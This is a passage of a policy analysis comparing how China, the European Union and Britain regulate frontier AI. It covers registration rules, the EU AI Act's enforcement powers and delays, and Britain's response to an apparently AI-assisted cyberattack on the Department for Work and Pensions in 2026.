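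The fear of disorder has had more influence on how people may use AI than on how companies develop it. The table lists some of the main rules, drawn from 24 Chasa and The Straits Times' *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*

| In force since | Main requirements |
| --- | --- |
| August 2023 | Companies must obtain training data legally and keep prohibited content out of their answers. Services that could shape public opinion must register before launch. |
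| September 2025 | AI-generated content must carry a label. |
| July 2026 | AI companions must not simulate romance with minors, and must remind users to take a break after two hours. |

Registration is the most powerful of these rules. A new service that could influence public opinion cannot go on the market until officials register it, so they can block it without announcing a ban. In most other countries, a company can sell a model unless somebody stops it. But registration applies only to public services, so it would not prevent an accident while a company was training or testing a model.

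President Xi Jinping said in July that AI must remain "always under human control", and called for laws, early-warning systems and emergency plans. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused "hostile forces" of using AI to create political rumours. Chen's complaint is about political speech, which China would be able to restrict through stricter censorship without slowing AI research.

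Chinese ministries can also obstruct each other. Those of equal rank cannot give each other orders, so they have to bargain until someone above them decides, a system political scientists call "fragmented authoritarianism". The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main AI regulator, but the police and the market regulator share the work, and other ministries promote the industry. The State Council included a draft general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, and The Straits Times reports that China still has no single AI law. This may be partly because ministries are rivals, and partly because leaders prefer narrow rules, which are easier to change. Neither would prevent an emergency freeze, since the leadership can overrule every ministry at once.

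China's closest equivalent to an election is the Communist Party congress due in autumn 2027, which will choose the top leadership. Leaders have reason to avoid a visible AI disaster before then, but also to avoid weakening the economy, so the timing of the congress does not clearly make a restriction more likely.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington on 24 September 2026 but did not agree on safety protocols, according to The Indian Express. The next day, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. Such talks could help each government tell whether an incident was an accident or an attack, but they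 do not limit what either country's companies may build.

China would accept a lasting limit on frontier AI only if it had less to lose from one. That could happen if the United States limited its own developers in a way that Chinese officials could check. Without such US limits, a serious accident in China would probably lead to a pause like the nuclear freeze of 2011. The leadership could announce it in a day and lift it once officials had written new rules.

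### The European Union

Europeans use far more frontier AI than they build. Their best-known developer, the French company Mistral, is much smaller than the American and Chinese leaders. If frontier AI follows the pattern of the 737 MAX, the EU will probably be one of the first to restrict it.

European leaders have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from their small industry. In 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron said that if the Americans and Chinese had all the leading companies, Europe might have the best regulations but "we won't be regulating anything". European companies also fear that a worldwide slowdown would help the American giants keep their lead, according to 24 Chasa. A country with a small industry may resist restrictions because it hopes the industry will grow.

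France also wants to host data centres, and Macron has advertised its plentiful nuclear electricity to AI companies. The reactors France kept after Fukushima have therefore given it a larger stake in AI.

A new EU law has to pass several veto points. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most laws, though the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, can ask it for a proposal. Parliament and a "qualified majority" in the Council then have to approve the law. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35% can block the law.

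France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, so they need only one small ally to block a law. In November 2023, they opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and proposed codes of conduct instead. They later accepted binding rules, which were strictest for the most powerful models, and the act became law in 2024.

The AI Act matters because it gives the Commission power to act without going through this process again. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in roughly four steps:

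1. Demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. Evaluate the model, if necessary with outside experts.
3. Require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk.
4. Restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can take the last step without a vote in Parliament or the Council, though the developer can go to court. Models still stay on sale if nobody acts, but the legal default has changed. The veto points that once protected developers now make the Commission's new powers harder to remove, because removing them would take another EU law, which only the Commission could propose.

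The Indian Express reports fines of up to 7% of a company's annual revenue. That maximum applies to banned uses of AI, while the maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover. Losing access to the European market could cost a large company much more than the fine.

The powers have gaps. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so the July attack on Hugging Face fell into a legal grey area. Enforcement also requires people who understand the models, but the Commission's AI safety unit had only about 40 staff in September, and its panel of 60 scientific advisers had been in place only since June.

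The EU has delayed other parts of the act. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan.

| Date | Part of the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI-generated sexual images without consent and of children begins |
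| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses begin, 16 months late |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin, a year late |

24 Chasa attributes the delay to pressure from European companies. This fits the idea that companies with a stake in using a technology can also block rules. The EU delayed only the high-risk duties, which affect thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers, and not the rules for frontier models, which mainly affect a few foreign developers. Germany's large manufacturers were among the critics. In 2025, the chief executives of Siemens and the software company SAP called for changes to EU rules on AI and data, and that November Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked for a year's delay.

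The Commission was still undecided when the AI incidents of 2026 became public. On 4 September, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, met senior officials to discuss her priorities for the coming year. Her new AI adviser, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who also chairs Siemens, described how Europe could profit from AI, while others raised safety concerns. According to someone briefed on the meeting, the commissioners came away unsure whether stricter rules would hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. Von der Leyen later planned to invite leading developers to discuss slowing their race to build more powerful models. That month the Commission also proposed a ban on chatbots that make children emotionally dependent on them. The ban needs approval from Parliament and the Council to become law.

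The German Greens campaigned against nuclear power for decades and helped close their country's reactors. No green party has campaigned against AI for that long, and green parties have not played the same role in AI policy. In the European Parliament, they supported the AI Act and criticised the plan to delay it, but they hold only about 7% of the seats. They have also sometimes disagreed with each other. When Germany opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, a Green, Robert Habeck, led the economy ministry, which argued that laws should regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

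Elections are unlikely to hurry the Commission, because voters do not choose it directly and the next European election is in 2029. France elects a new president in spring 2027, and the result could change the position of an important government in the Council.

The Commission could probably block one dangerous American model without much public resistance, but limiting all frontier models would leave European companies with older or narrower systems than their competitors elsewhere. The EU is therefore most likely to become willing to use its powers widely if better substitutes appear, meaning models that do most of what companies want without the same dangers. A European frontier model would reduce dependence on the United States, but it would also give the EU an industry to protect.

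### Britain

In Britain, a government with a secure majority can pass almost any law. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024. The unelected House of Lords can usually delay a bill for about a year but cannot stop it for good, and courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. British ministers therefore face about as few veto points as the Swedish Social Democrats in Immergut's study.

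The House of Lords has already delayed a bill over AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes how a government data bill went back and forth between the two houses in a dispute over copyright and AI. The Lords gave way in June 2025. Labour had promised in 2024 to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 it still had not introduced a bill to do so. Veto points cannot explain this delay, because nobody had tried to block such a bill.

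A simpler explanation is that AI was not a priority. The subject seemed "largely peripheral" to Andy Burnham when he became prime minister in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he later admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet. This helps explain his first months in office, but Labour had already been in power for two years under Keir Starmer.

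The minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason at the Labour Party conference in late September. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a large language model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright holders can sue a developer that copies their works without permission, but that is different from a ban on training. They can also settle for money, and their claims have nothing to do with whether a model is safe.

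On 12 October, Narayan (2026) made a stronger argument in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, saying that no country can isolate itself because developers share increasingly capable models openly. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In a September letter to a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) had kept "the full range of potential interventions" open. Both statements left the government free to do nothing for now.

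Britain has a larger stake in building AI than it had in building reactors in 2011, but foreign companies own much of the industry. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, is based in London and belongs to an American company. Narayan wants more AI built in Britain. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that in early December he said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, but that Britain could reduce the risks in the long term only by building the technology itself. On that view, a restriction at home would make Britain less safe. If Britain banned American models, its companies and public services would also have few British substitutes.

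Opponents have supporters in every large party but control none of them. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system capable of seriously damaging British security, and would let ministers restrict systems that might lead to it. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without its help.

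Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reports that the Commons did not debate regulating advanced AI in its main chamber until 19 November. An MP from Plaid Cymru, a small Welsh party, led the debate. The next general election is not due until 2029, so ministers had little reason to fear losing votes soon.

A week after that debate, somebody attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and most welfare benefits. On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the attackers had used AI tools. The table separates what the government knew from what it proposed.

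| Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed | The department suffered a cyberattack and took online services down. Pensions and benefits continued. |
| The government's assessment | The attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers used AI tools. |
| Unknown | Who did it, which tools they used, and whether they took personal data. The department had found no evidence that they did. |
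| Ordered | An urgent investigation, reviews of cyber defences, and a cabinet committee on AI with Burnham as chair. |
| Proposed | An international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and stricter cybersecurity rules for essential services. |
| New binding limits on frontier AI | None. |

Burnham first said the evidence indicated that AI was used, then that the government was "confirming" it. His office used the more cautious wording. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that Burnham did not explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Human misuse of a tool requires a different policy response from a system escaping its developer's control. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

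The National Cyber Security Centre had reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks before this attack. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at low cost. Better defences would therefore help even against attackers who use AI, and a British ban on frontier models would do little to stop attackers abroad. The government's response follows that logic and includes using more AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services.

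The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed, would tighten security rules for services such as energy and health, and extend them to data centres. Companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Although the attack was on a government department, an amendment would only commit ministers to reviewing whether the rules should also cover government services. Neither the bill nor the amendment would limit what an AI developer can build or release.

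Burnham had received another warning that weekend. The directors of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote to him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems, according to Self's *Burnham* (2026), although they stressed how uncertain they were. The letter and the attack came within days of each other, so it is hard to say which changed Burnham's mind. His main proposals fit the letter better. The compact would ask countries to agree on four "guardrails":

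- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to agree the compact at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the plan. But Burnham has taken the question from a parliament he controls to a forum that works by consensus, where the United States or China can refuse. G20 agreements are also not legally binding. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would reject any "globalist scheme" to control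 AI.

He has a reasonable case for this because British law cannot regulate a model in California. But Parliament could require developers that sell in Britain to allow testing and report incidents, both of which he wants other countries to agree to. Before Burnham's appearance, his office said the existing approach might not always be enough (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026). The day after the appearance, the government still would not commit to new AI laws (Khan, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, 2026).

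Stronger organised opposition, especially among Labour MPs, is most likely to change this. Those MPs can threaten the government's majority before 2029. In September, only a little over 70 members across both houses and all parties supported Sobel's ban, too few to force Burnham to act. If that number grew, or if Labour started losing votes over AI in local elections, the same weak veto points that have allowed the government to delay would let it pass a law within months.
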